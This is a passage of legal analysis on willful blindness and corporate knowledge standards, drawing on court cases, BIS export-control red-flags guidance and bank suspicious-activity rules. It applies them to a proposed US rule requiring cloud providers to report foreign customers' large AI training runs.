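The closest of these cases to cloud computing involved a shipper of containers. According to the Illinois State Bar Association's *U.S. v. Tantchev*, a summary of the 2019 decision, customers packed stolen cars into containers that the defendant exported, and he said he had never looked inside. The Seventh Circuit approved the ostrich instruction, partly because the defendant, with his years in the business, had cut off his normal curiosity by never looking. An IaaS provider also handles content that its customers supply, but it may have promised not to inspect that content or may be unable to.

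All the defendants in these cases failed to ask, so the different outcomes seem to depend mostly on how strong and specific the warning signs were. An unpublished, nonbinding Ninth Circuit ruling (2016) fits this pattern. Strangers had offered the defendant $200 to unload unidentified cargo, and he rode for hours in a van to a deserted beach at midnight while others audibly discussed unloading marijuana. The court held that a jury could treat his failure to ask as deliberate ignorance. In practice, evidence of strong suspicion can also help prove avoidance, even though *Global-Tech* makes them separate requirements.

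Motive is the other disputed point. In the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Heredia* (2007), border agents found 349 pounds of marijuana, packed among dryer sheets, in a car Heredia had borrowed from her aunt. She had noticed a detergent smell and did not believe her aunt's explanation. She admitted suspecting drugs, but said she did so only after passing the last freeway exit before the checkpoint, when it was too dangerous to stop. She argued that prosecutors should have to prove she stayed ignorant in order to have a defense.

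The majority disagreed. It reasoned that someone who cannot safely check has not deliberately avoided the truth, but that otherwise a person's reason for not checking does not affect whether they had enough information to "know". Judge Andrew Kleinfeld objected that the rule would make package carriers felons. He argued that FedEx must know some parcels contain drugs, yet it chooses not to open every parcel, to save time and money and avoid offending customers. The majority replied that because only a tiny percentage of parcels are illegal, it is not highly probable that any particular one is. But if a parcel leaks white powder and the carrier doesn't investigate, the carrier may be liable.

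The majority's answer helps a cloud provider that has no suspicions about a given tenant. Under the same answer, a provider in the Ninth Circuit that strongly suspects a tenant cannot excuse itself by saying it avoided asking to keep the customer happy. The circuit's current jury guidance, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, protects defendants who were only "negligent, careless, or foolish" and still has no separate motive requirement.

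### Knowing that it happens somewhere

The exchange about FedEx also shows that a firm can be nearly certain of something in general while knowing nothing about any particular customer. Suppose a provider rents clusters to 400 foreign tenants, and each independently has a 0.5 percent chance of training a reportable model. The chance that at least one is doing so is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. The provider's managers could be confident that someone was training a reportable model on its machines without suspecting any particular tenant.

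In *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, considered whether eBay was liable for counterfeit Tiffany jewelry sold on its site. eBay knew that some sellers were offering counterfeits, and it removed the listings that Tiffany reported. Tiffany had bought samples and found that roughly three quarters were fake. The trial judge doubted its methods but accepted that a significant share of the listings were counterfeit. The appeals court held that general awareness did not make eBay liable for the remaining listings, because trademark law required knowledge of particular listings. It added that a company with reason to suspect counterfeiting may not deliberately avoid learning about particular sales, but found that eBay had not done so.

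Copyright law reaches a similar result by statute. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 protects a hosting service from liability for users' uploads if it doesn't know of infringing material or of facts that make infringement apparent, or if it removes the material quickly once it does. The Act also states that a service need not monitor its users or seek out infringement. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) explains that courts therefore require knowledge of specific infringing material, because a duty triggered by general awareness would force services to search for infringement.

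*Viacom v. YouTube* (2d Cir. 2012) is the leading example. A YouTube employee had estimated that at least 75 percent of the site's streams contained copyrighted material, but the Second Circuit held that this estimate alone did not show that YouTube knew about any particular video. The court also held that, although services cannot be required to monitor for infringement, a service that deliberately avoids learning about a specific infringing video can still count as knowing about it, under the doctrine of willful blindness. It sent the case back to the trial court, which found no such avoidance.

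The 2024 proposal would probably have required specific knowledge as well, because providers had to report "a covered transaction" of which they had knowledge. General awareness that some foreign tenants train large models would not identify a particular transaction. But this distinction protects a cloud provider less than it protects eBay. eBay had millions of listings that no employee read, whereas a tenant renting thousands of chips usually negotiates a contract with a salesperson, so a general suspicion can quickly become a suspicion about a specific tenant.

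### Taamneh and Cox

Two recent Supreme Court decisions limit online companies' liability for their users' wrongs, even when the companies know their services are being misused. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. They argued that the companies knew the group was using their services to recruit and raise money and did too little to stop it. The justices unanimously rejected the claim. The companies were liable only if they had knowingly given substantial assistance to the attack, and the justices found that they had the same arm's-length relationship with the group as with any other user. They also found no general duty to remove customers known to be using a service for illegal ends.

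The Supreme Court heard argument in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* on 1 December 2025 and decided the case on 25 March 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's case page. Cox sells internet access, and Sony and other music companies had won a $1 billion verdict against it because its subscribers shared music illegally. Cox had received 163,148 infringement notices, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*, so it knew far more than that piracy happens in general. It could connect a notice to an account, but not to the person using the connection.

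All nine justices ruled for Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven of them that a provider is liable for contributing to infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement, shown by either encouraging infringement or offering a service tailored to it. Mann's *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider* summarizes the opinion as holding that "mere knowledge" is not enough. Ochoa thinks the majority seemingly discarded a standard that appeals courts had used for over 50 years, which made a company liable if it knew of infringement and materially contributed to it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, would have kept open liability for aiding and abetting, a theory that Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins in ISP Copyright Liability* connects to *Taamneh*. Haug Partners' *Internet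 Service Providers Need Not Face the Music for Consumer Piracy* recounts her worry that the majority had removed providers' incentive to police their users.

*Cox* does not free cloud providers from reporting rules triggered by knowledge. Sony sought to hold Cox liable for its subscribers' infringement, so the question was whether Cox shared their fault. Under a reporting rule, a provider is liable for its own failure to report, whether or not it wanted the customer to succeed. Notices like those Cox received did not make it liable for infringement, but they would be strong evidence that a provider had learned of a reportable event. *Taamneh* is similar, because the plaintiffs there could not identify a duty to act on knowledge, and a reporting rule creates one.

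### Whether blindness deserves the same blame

The case for treating avoidance as knowledge usually rests on the claim that both are equally blameworthy. Kennedy, who had dissented in *Jewell*, challenged this claim as the lone dissenter in *Global-Tech*. He compared a lawyer who knowingly helps a client lie in court with one who avoids learning that the client is lying, and doubted that they deserve the same blame. How much blame each deserves might depend on the person's reasons, as the legal scholars David Luban and Deborah Hellman had suggested. Kennedy concluded that legislatures, not judges, should decide whether to punish avoidance. He also thought blame was a poor guide in patent law, which exists to encourage invention and not to give wrongdoers what they deserve.

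In *The Ostrich Instruction* (Journal of Criminal Law and Criminology, 1990), law professor Ira Robbins argued that deliberate ignorance is closer to recklessness than to knowledge, and that a legislature that wants to punish recklessness should write that into the statute. The Seventh Circuit cited his article in Janis's case for what it called the most powerful criticism of the instruction, that it tends to let juries convict for negligence. That risk seems especially serious for large firms. After a training run comes to light, investigators can usually find an invoice or support ticket that looks like an obvious clue, and jurors may go from thinking that someone should have noticed to concluding that the firm didn't want to know.

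In *Criminally Ignorant* (2019), the legal philosopher Alexander Sarch defends a limited version of the doctrine, in which willful ignorance can be as blameworthy as knowledge, but only when the person has breached a sufficiently serious duty to find out. This suits companies better than a rule about private motives, because one can ask what a firm in that business ought to check. For cloud providers, however, the answer depends partly on whether the reporting rule itself requires them to examine their tenants' work. A provider with no such legal duty has done less wrong by not looking, unless the danger is serious enough to create a moral duty on its own.

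The judges in *Heredia* came closest to directly debating how willful blindness applies to firms. Kleinfeld would excuse a carrier that skips inspections for ordinary business reasons, while the majority would hold it responsible once a particular parcel gave an unmistakable sign of contraband. The majority's view seems more useful for a reporting rule, because the government needs to know about the training run whatever the provider's motive for keeping quiet. The argument that motive affects blame carries more weight when the penalty is prison.

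### A sales manager's instruction

Suppose a foreign customer asks a US provider for 20,000 linked Nvidia H100 chips for six months. At full speed, these would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, three times the interim threshold in Order 14110. Suppose also that a rule requires a provider to report any foreign customer's training run above that threshold if the provider "knows" of it, and that the rule does not define "knows", so *Global-Tech* applies.

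On the first call, the tenant's engineer asks how quickly a failed job can restart from saved model weights. The sales manager, who has worked with AI laboratories for years, messages a colleague that this is "almost certainly their next big model". The manager then tells the sales staff to discuss chips, dates and prices with the tenant but not to ask about the project. Nobody asks, the run goes ahead, and the provider files no report.

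The message is good evidence of what the manager actually believed, whereas the size of the order alone would mainly show what a reasonable manager would have thought. The instruction to staff is a deliberate action to avoid learning more, like Sham's silence toward his lawyer or the changed commute that the judges imagined in Janis's case. The manager is therefore willfully blind. Saying that the tenant disliked questions would not help the manager under *Heredia*, though Kleinfeld would have required proof that the manager wanted to be able to deny knowledge later.

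If the manager had thought there was a one in three chance of a reportable run, because the tenant also sells weather forecasts, the same instruction would be reckless but would not satisfy the test. It also would not satisfy the test if the manager sincerely believed that all the chips were for forecasting, even if that belief was foolish.

The result is less clear if the instruction not to ask came before the suspicion. Suppose the provider has told its staff for ten years not to ask any tenant about its work, out of respect for trade secrets, and the manager becomes suspicious only after the contract is signed. The manager leaves the policy in place and does nothing else. Janis's case suggests that this is mere lack of curiosity, but the shipping case suggests that a jury could find that an experienced manager had deliberately stopped being curious. If an engineer had the suspicion and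 an unsuspecting manager gave the instruction, officials would also have to persuade a court to combine what the two employees knew, a problem familiar from banking cases.

Under the definition in the 2024 proposal, officials would not need the instruction to establish knowledge, because the manager's message shows awareness of a high probability. The provider would have had 15 days to report.

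## How export controls turn red flags into a duty to ask

The 2024 proposal took its definition of knowledge from the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the main US rules on exports of goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. Exporters have applied that definition since the early 1990s, and BIS has published guidance on when they must question a customer and when they must stop a sale. The proposal copied the definition without the guidance, so cloud providers would have had much less help than exporters in applying it.

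### A definition borrowed from bribery law

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) of 1977 forbids companies to bribe foreign officials, including through local agents. A company that pays an agent rarely sees where the money goes, so the Act needs a standard for when the company "knows" that some of it will reach an official. The original Act covered a company with "reason to know". In 1988, Congress replaced that standard with one that closely follows the high-probability test in the *Model Penal Code*, including its exception for honest belief. In a 2004 letter reproduced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Record of Comments*, the Industry Coalition on Technology Transfer (ICOTT), a group of trade associations, pointed out that the congressional report on the bill ruled out mere negligence.

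Export regulators faced a similar problem in 1991. New rules against the spread of weapons of mass destruction required a license for almost any item, even a computer cable, if the exporter knew that it would go to a weapons program. According to ICOTT, the drafters deliberately chose the FCPA's definition for these rules, and the American Bar Association's international law section also dated the definition to 1991. Carlson and Huneke's *How Not to Stand Out Like a Sore Thumb (Part 2)* dates the "high probability" standard in the EAR to 1996. The Commerce Department reissued the whole EAR that year, after the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS) published its proposal, *Export Administration Regulation; Simplification of Export Administration Regulations* (1995). The 1996 text therefore probably carried over an existing definition.

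The EAR version omits the FCPA's exception for honest belief and adds a sentence on inferring awareness from a person's disregard or avoidance of facts. The missing exception may change little, because an exporter who sincerely believes that a buyer is legitimate is unlikely to be aware of a high probability that the buyer is not. But that exporter has no express defense to cite.

Carlson and Huneke, a consultant and a lawyer who advise companies on export enforcement, use *United States v. Kozeny* (2d Cir. 2011) to show how prosecutors prove awareness in bribery cases. The defendant knew that corruption was pervasive in a former Soviet state and that sales of state-owned companies there were especially prone to it. He also knew of press reports accusing his business partner of past corruption, and he had put shell companies between himself and the partner. None of these facts directly proved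 that he knew of a bribe, but together they supported a finding that he was aware of a high probability of one. Carlson and Huneke expect BIS to build export cases the same way.

### The guidance, step by step

*Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) sets out the Bureau of Industry and Security's six-step advice to exporters, although it states that it "does not change or interpret" the EAR.

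First, a firm decides whether a transaction has red flags, meaning abnormal circumstances that suggest the goods may be intended for an improper user, use or destination. BIS's examples include a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers, and a customer that wants 120-volt equipment for a country with 220-volt power.

Second, a firm that finds a red flag must look into the suspicious circumstances and ask about the end use, the end user and the destination. If the information that reaches the firm contains no red flag, the firm may rely on what the customer says and has no duty to "go behind" it, unless another part of the EAR expressly requires a check. The website version of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Know your customer guidance* describes the duty to inquire as a duty to "exercise due diligence" and to ensure that the end use is appropriate, which sounds more demanding.

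If BIS applied this step to cloud computing, a provider could believe a tenant that described itself as an animation studio and ordered an ordinary number of chips. But if the studio's engineers then asked for help restarting a failed language-model run, the provider would have to find out what the studio was doing. The provider would not have to search the studio's account for such signs beforehand.

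Third, the firm must not "self-blind" by cutting off information that would normally reach it. BIS's example is a company that has its sales staff tell customers not to discuss what the product is for or where it is going. Such a policy would not protect the company from liability, and BIS would usually treat it as an aggravating factor in an enforcement case.

The sales manager in the earlier example did something slightly different by telling staff not to ask a tenant about its project. Without a red flag, staff have no duty to ask, so their silence alone would not break the guidance, although telling the tenant's engineers not to discuss the project would. But in the manager's case, the size of the order and the engineer's question about saved model weights would have been red flags, and the instruction not to ask would have stopped the inquiry that the second step requires.

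The fourth step concerns employees' knowledge, which BIS can attribute to the firm. The firm therefore needs procedures that bring suspicious information to responsible senior officials, and BIS warns that failing to set them up could itself be a form of self-blinding. In the case where an engineer suspects a training run and an unsuspecting manager tells staff not to ask, government officials could attribute the engineer's suspicion to the company and criticize it for having no channel between the two. The guidance does not settle whether officials may combine two employees' information when neither employee's information is suspicious alone.

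Fifth, the firm reconsiders everything after its inquiry. It may go ahead if it can explain or justify the red flags. If it cannot and goes ahead anyway, it risks "having had 'knowledge'". An unresolved red flag is strong evidence of knowledge but does not prove it, since officials would still have to show an awareness of high probability.

Finally, a firm that still has reasons for concern must either drop the transaction or send BIS all the relevant information, usually as a license application, and wait for an answer.

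The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had expanded its list of sample red flags from 12 to 19 by October 2023 and to 29 by January 2026. Many of the newer entries concern advanced chips, and one addresses IaaS providers. The last entry applies when a firm knows that a foreign party to a sale has an owner on the Entity List, the US list of foreign organizations that generally cannot receive controlled goods without a license. The firm then has an "affirmative duty" to determine how much of the company the listed owner holds. If it cannot find out, it must obtain any license the owner would need. This entry is more exact than the older ones because it specifies what the firm must find out and what it must do if it cannot. BIS suspended the entry for a year in November 2025.

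### The 2004 proposal

On 13 October 2004, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed revising both its definition of "knowledge" and its "red flags" guidance. *Revised “Knowledge” Definition, Revision of “Red Flags” Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) would have made four changes to the definition. The most important was a reasonable-person test, under which a firm knows a fact if a reasonable person in its situation would conclude that the fact is more likely than not. "More likely than not" would also have replaced "high probability" in the part about a firm's actual awareness. BIS would have added "inter alia" (among other things) to the sentence on inference, so that officials could infer awareness from evidence other than disregard or avoidance, and deleted "known to a person" from the phrase about disregarding facts.

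These changes would have affected firms that thought too little about a sale as well as those that had doubts. An exporter that sees a 60 percent chance that a buyer will pass its goods to a weapons program could argue under the existing definition that this is not a high probability, but under the 2004 text it would have knowledge. The 2004 text would also attribute knowledge to an exporter that never thinks about the question, if the order would have worried any sensible person in the trade. Under a test of awareness, that exporter is only negligent.

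BIS proposed raising the number of listed red flags from 12 to 23. The new examples included a buyer that spelled its name differently on different shipments, and a delivery address in a free trade zone. BIS said the red flags a firm should notice depend on its role in the transaction. A manufacturer should notice when a customer's specifications do not fit the stated use, while a freight forwarder might be better placed to notice an odd stop on the route. To show how a firm could resolve a flag, BIS described a customer that suddenly changed its delivery instructions because a fire had damaged the original facility.

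The draft would have given the guidance more legal weight. BIS proposed removing the statement that the guidance did not change or interpret the EAR. It also proposed treating a policy of avoiding "bad" information as evidence of knowledge, whereas the existing text treats it as an aggravating factor.

In return, BIS offered exporters a safe harbor, meaning protection from liability if they took specified steps. An exporter would first have to obtain any license required for the item or destination, check the parties against government lists, and identify and resolve the red flags. Before going ahead, it would also have to report the flags and how it had resolved them to BIS's Office of Enforcement Analysis. BIS expected to answer most reports within 45 days. It could agree that the exporter had resolved the flags, ask for more information, take more time, or notify the exporter that it needed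 a license. If BIS agreed, the exporter would be protected from a later claim that a reasonable person would have known the troubling fact. The protection would not cover an exporter that actually knew the fact, was aware that it was more likely than not true, or had left relevant information out of its report.

### What exporters objected to

BIS received 18 public comments, most of them opposed to the new definition. BIS had written that "more likely than not" only stated the existing standard more clearly, because companies already treated such facts as highly probable. David Kirby of the consultancy CustomsPoint replied that most people would take "more likely than not" to mean 51 percent or more and "high probability" to mean perhaps 80 to 100 percent. The Office of Advocacy, which represents small firms within the US government, cited court decisions that treat the two phrases as different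 standards of proof. Boeing added that careful exporters might already be using "more likely than not" as a margin of safety, and would need an even lower threshold to keep a margin if it became the legal minimum. This undercuts BIS's argument, because a firm that stops a sale at 51 percent may do so to stay safely below a higher legal threshold.

ICOTT and Computer Associates, a software company, objected that the reasonable-person test would turn negligence into knowledge. Other companies doubted that the test suited large firms. Sun Microsystems, a computer maker, saw some value in it but called knowledge an "anthropomorphic concept". It said that a multinational firm would have to collect and compare information held by thousands of employees in 90 or more countries. ICOTT argued that automated sales systems could check customers against government lists but could not account for rumors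 that scattered employees had heard. Cloud providers could make the same argument about small accounts that customers open online. The argument is weaker for a contract worth millions of dollars, which salespeople and engineers usually discuss with the customer.

Several commenters objected to one proposed red flag, a customer known or suspected to have "dealings with embargoed countries". Many European and Canadian companies traded lawfully with countries such as Cuba, so the flag would have applied to a large share of ordinary customers. Michael Deal, a Tennessee export lawyer, argued that evasiveness need not be suspicious, because buyers often refuse to explain how they will use a product to protect trade secrets. An AI laboratory could refuse to describe its next model for the same reason, but the provider would still need an answer if the rest of the order suggested a reportable run.

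Few exporters liked the safe harbor. The Semiconductor Industry Association did not expect its members to use it, because preparing the report would take as much work as applying for a license and give weaker protection. ICOTT complained that only exporters without serious doubts would qualify. It also thought it unfair that a firm warned by BIS about a buyer would lose the sale while competitors that had never asked could keep selling to that buyer, so it urged BIS to publish the buyer's name. The Customs and International Trade Bar Association liked the idea more but asked that firms get credit toward lower penalties for reporting suspicious deals they had declined.

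At a meeting with BIS officials on 8 March 2005, Catherine Thornberry, an export consultant, asked why BIS needed to change the definition. Roger Pincus, a Commerce Department lawyer, answered that the change was meant to make the definition clearer, but acknowledged that many commenters disagreed that it would. Officials said they were still considering the comments. BIS appears not to have pursued the proposal further. The guidance's amendment history shows no changes between 1997 and 2013, and the definition still refers to a high probability.

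### Whether the current definition is subjective

The 2004 episode supports the view that the existing definition depends on what a particular firm was aware of. If the definition already covered everything a reasonable person would have concluded, BIS had little reason to add a sentence saying so. BIS also described the safe harbor as protection from knowledge imputed under the reasonable-person standard "stated in the new definition", which suggests the standard was new. The FCPA's history supports the same reading, since Congress had dropped "reason to know" from that Act before the export regulators borrowed its definition. Congress has also written constructive knowledge into other laws when it wanted to, and Carlson and Huneke note that the Iran Sanctions Act of 1996 expressly covers a person who "should have known".

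BIS could answer that it was only spelling out what the definition already meant. It wrote in 2004 that replacing "high probability" was "not a change from current policy and practice". That remark concerned the probability wording, but BIS also said that the reasonable-person test would help the public understand the definition, which suggests it saw the test as a clarification. The definition lists "reason to know" as a form of knowledge, and lawyers usually read that phrase objectively. Even the American Bar Association's section, which opposed the change, described the existing inquiry as covering what a party "should have known". An agency may also propose clearer wording for a rule it believes it already has, so a proposal's failure is weak evidence of what the old text means.

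The subjective reading still seems stronger, because the definition depends on "awareness" and a person cannot be aware of something they never noticed. When BIS wrote "knows or should know" in the preamble to its 2024 cloud proposal, it was again describing a standard that it had tried and failed to add to the definition.

In practice the two readings may lead to similar results, because officials prove awareness from circumstances. Carlson and Huneke list seven joint alerts and notices with red flags that US agencies published between June 2022 and December 2023, in addition to BIS's own list. They think a firm could hardly claim afterwards that it hadn't understood the risks. Such lists show that a firm could have recognized a warning sign, but officials must still show that the sign appeared in a particular sale and that someone at the firm saw it or avoided seeing it. Carlson and Huneke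 also advise a firm facing red flags to establish "actual knowledge" that nobody will evade the rules. This is prudent but goes beyond the guidance, which lets a firm proceed once it has a satisfactory explanation.

### Violations without knowledge

A firm can also violate the EAR unknowingly. In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia held that the Commerce Department could impose civil penalties for export violations without proving knowledge. The Bar Association's section called this the "strict liability standard" and warned in 2004 that the reasonable-person test would leave little practical difference between strict liability and a knowledge requirement.

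Strict liability helps officials only if the EAR prohibits what the firm did regardless of what it knew. If an advanced chip needs a license for a certain country because of its performance, an exporter that ships it there without one is liable, even if the chip went there only because a clerk mistyped the address. By contrast, a computer cable may need a license only if the exporter knows that it will go to a weapons program. An exporter that does not know this has violated nothing, so strict liability has no effect. A reporting rule with a knowledge trigger is like the rule for the cable, because a provider that does not know of a training run has no duty to report it.

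General Prohibition Ten extends the EAR to firms that did not export anything themselves. It forbids anyone to proceed with a transaction in an item subject to the EAR with knowledge that a violation involving that item has occurred, is about to occur or is intended. It covers financing and servicing as well as selling. In a 2004 comment, Boeing worried that a lower standard of knowledge might force it to stop servicing an airplane it had exported lawfully, even while the plane was carrying passengers for its legitimate owner.

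BIS applied the prohibition to banks in guidance issued in October 2024. According to *New BIS Guidance to Financial Institutions on Best Practices for Compliance* (Abdelhady, 2024), banks may not ignore signs that a customer's claims of compliance are false. BIS accepts that a bank will usually have too little information to judge every transaction before it goes through, so it recommends checking the names in cross-border payments against certain lists in real time and looking for other red flags afterwards. If a bank finds a problem in a completed payment and does nothing, BIS may treat the bank as having knowledge when the same customer sends another payment.

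This approach could work for cloud providers, which may also see the significance of a transaction only after it has started. They could use their records of an earlier training run to infer what a repeat customer would likely do with its next order. But under General Prohibition Ten, a bank is liable for going ahead with a suspicious payment, so it can avoid liability by refusing. A cloud provider that refused to renew a contract would still have to report the earlier run if the reporting rule covered it.

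### Letters that end a firm's ignorance

BIS can also tell a firm about a risk directly. Several provisions of the EAR let it send an "is informed" notice, which tells the firm that it needs a license for a particular export or customer. In August 2022, for example, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a license to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China. After such a notice, BIS does not have to prove what the firm knew about the buyer's plans, because the notice creates the license requirement.

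Information from BIS can also create knowledge without an "is informed" notice. According to Abdelhady, a bank that reports a suspicious transaction may receive further information from BIS that "would establish knowledge" of a violation. The bank can then no longer claim to have had only a vague suspicion, and it risks violating General Prohibition Ten if it continues to process related payments.

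Officials could send a cloud provider a similar letter saying that a certain tenant was probably training a reportable model. The provider would then find it very hard to deny awareness of a high probability. This would help officials who already suspected the tenant and wanted details such as the number of chips or the dates of the run. It would not reveal training runs unknown to the government, which are a large part of what a reporting rule is meant to uncover. Letters also have the drawback that ICOTT identified in 2004, since a tenant could move to a competitor that had not received one.

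### Three enforcement cases

In November 2024, BIS fined GlobalFoundries, a US chip manufacturer, $500,000 for sending 74 shipments of chip wafers, worth about $17 million, to SJ Semiconductor, a Chinese company on the Entity List. A data-entry mistake had kept its screening system from catching the shipments, and GlobalFoundries reported the violations itself. BIS did not need to show that the company knew about the violations or avoided learning of them, because the shipments required a license whatever the company knew.

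Cadence Design Systems, a US maker of chip-design software and hardware, agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million in criminal and civil penalties. It had sold design tools to China's National University of Defense Technology, which the US had put on the Entity List in 2015 over its work on military supercomputers. The university bought the tools under the name Central South CAD Center. A few months after the listing, Cadence's head of sales in China told colleagues to use that name in English and to use the university's real name only in Chinese characters. Sales staff also hid the customer's identity from Cadence's compliance staff.

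In the Cadence case, some employees knew who the customer was, so prosecutors did not have to infer knowledge from a failure to ask. Concealing this from the compliance staff did not protect the company, which was responsible for what its sales employees knew and did. The case fits BIS's warning, in the fourth step of its guidance, that an employee's knowledge can become the firm's. A cloud provider might face the same problem if the salespeople who deal with a foreign laboratory have a financial reason to hide its plans from the team that files reports.

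Applied Materials, a US maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million over exports to SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. After the US added SMIC to the Entity List in 2020, Applied Materials kept sending it machines through a South Korean subsidiary that assembled them. The penalty was twice the value of the shipments. Applied Materials knew SMIC was the customer, so BIS did not have to infer that knowledge from efforts to avoid learning it. The case depended mainly on whether machines assembled in South Korea still needed a US license.

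BIS and prosecutors did not have to prove in any of the three cases that a firm had deliberately avoided the truth. Export officials can often rely on strict liability, so they may need to prove deliberate avoidance only where a license requirement depends on knowledge. The 2024 cloud proposal had no similar fallback. A provider that missed a training run because of a data-entry mistake like GlobalFoundries' would have had no duty to report the run, so BIS could not have fined it for failing to file.

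## How anti-money-laundering law makes banks look

A US bank would find it harder to avoid reporting by staying ignorant than a cloud provider would have under the 2024 proposal. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, the main US law against money laundering, ties some reports to what a bank knows or suspects, too. But it also requires banks to identify customers and monitor their transactions. A bank that seriously neglects those duties breaks the law even if no money was laundered. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury Department bureau, enforces the Act.

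### The compliance program

A bank must establish who its customers are. If the customer is a company, the bank must also identify anyone who owns 25 percent or more of it and one person who controls it, as National Law Review's *FinCEN’s Proposed CDD Rule* (2026) explains. The bank may accept what the customer says about its owners unless facts reasonably call that into question. Similarly, under the export guidance, a firm may believe a customer until a red flag appears.

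A bank can predict little about what a customer will do from knowing who the customer is, so it must also run an anti-money-laundering program. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), issued against Bank of America, lists what a program must contain: policies and controls, independent testing, a person in charge of day-to-day compliance, staff training, and continuing due diligence on customers. Due diligence includes understanding the purpose of each customer relationship and conducting "ongoing monitoring to identify and report suspicious transactions". Banks therefore have a duty to monitor even when there is no red flag.

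At a large bank, software does much of the monitoring. It compares transactions with patterns typical of money laundering, such as deposits in one country followed by quick cash withdrawals in another, and raises an alert when it finds a match. Investigators then review the alert and decide whether to report the activity.

### Knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect

The report is called a suspicious activity report. The rule behind it is section 1020.320 of title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* reproduces. A bank must file when a customer makes or attempts a transaction of at least $5,000, counting related payments together, and the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" one of these things:

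- The money comes from illegal activity, or the transaction is meant to disguise such money.
- The customer designed the transaction to evade the Act's requirements.
- The transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is unusual for that customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the available facts.

"Knows," "suspects" and "has reason to suspect" differ in meaning, whereas the 2024 proposal gave "know" and "reason to believe" a single definition. A bank "suspects" laundering if its staff think it may be happening, even if they do not think it highly probable. It "has reason to suspect" laundering if the facts would have made a reasonable banker suspicious, even if nobody at the bank was suspicious. The rule therefore combines constructive knowledge with a low degree of belief.

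If a cloud rule used the same words for training runs, a provider would have to file a report when its compliance officer saw a one-in-four chance that a run was reportable, because that would count as suspicion. A provider would also have to file if its invoices showed 4,000 linked chips running for eleven weeks, even if nobody had paid attention. Under BIS's definition of knowledge, probably neither provider would have to file.

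According to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that federal bank examiners use, a bank that detects a crime by one of its own insiders must report it whatever the amount. For other crimes, the reporting threshold is $5,000 if the bank can identify a suspect and $25,000 if it cannot.

The bank has 30 calendar days to file a report, starting when it first detects facts that may justify one. It may take another 30 days to identify a suspect, for a maximum of 60 in total, and it must telephone the authorities immediately about a scheme still under way. Because the deadline runs from detection, a bank could gain time by detecting slowly, but the monitoring duty removes much of that advantage.

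Banks and their employees are also not liable to anyone for filing a report or for failing to tell the customer about it. They may not tell the customer, or anyone the report would expose it to, that a report exists, and if someone subpoenas a report, they must refuse to produce it and notify FinCEN. In September 2026 the banking regulators and FinCEN confirmed that a bank may still ask a customer about the purpose of a transaction or the source of funds (Morrison Foerster, *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly*, 2026). The 2024 proposal did not ban telling the customer about a report.

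### Thirty-one withdrawals in Boston

Banks must also report any cash transaction above $10,000 within 15 days, however innocent it looks. Because the transaction itself triggers the duty, the bank's state of mind affects only the punishment. A prosecution under this rule raised the general question of what a company knows when each employee knows only some of the facts.

On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, James McDonough withdrew cash from corporate accounts at one branch of the Bank of New England by giving a single teller two to four checks at once. Each check was for less than $10,000, but he received one bundle of cash worth more than $10,000. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, after a grand jury subpoenaed it. A jury convicted the bank of 31 felonies but acquitted McDonough and the two head tellers accused of helping it avoid filing reports.

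In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, upheld the convictions. The bank argued that the rules had not given fair warning that several small checks could count as one reportable transaction. The court disagreed because the regulation defined a transaction as a "physical transfer of currency" and McDonough had received the cash in a single handover each time.

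The felony charges also required willfulness, meaning that the bank knew of its duty and intended to violate it. The trial judge told the jurors that if any employee learned on the job that multiple checks required a report, the bank knew it. She added that the bank's knowledge was "the sum of the knowledge of all of the employees", so if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it.

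The bank objected that the instruction would convict it for poor internal communication. The First Circuit answered that large companies compartmentalize knowledge, and that a company cannot claim innocence on the ground that no single employee connected the information. The court called the instruction "not only proper but necessary".

To convict, the jurors had to find not only collective knowledge but also that either an employee had willfully failed to file or the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. They could consider how the bank trained staff, whether it checked their compliance and how it responded to warnings. The evidence included a May 1983 memo that told head tellers to report multiple transactions totaling more than $10,000 in a day. An auditor had also discussed the subject with the two head tellers at McDonough's branch. A former teller testified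 that one of those head tellers had once chosen not to file because McDonough was "a good customer". Employees also guessed that he was a bookmaker.

Individual employees apparently knew so much that the jury may not have needed to combine their knowledge. In *The Mythology of Aggregate Corporate Knowledge* (1997), the lawyers Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein argued that the case does not support convicting a company whose employees were all innocent, and is better read as one about a company that avoided learning its duties.

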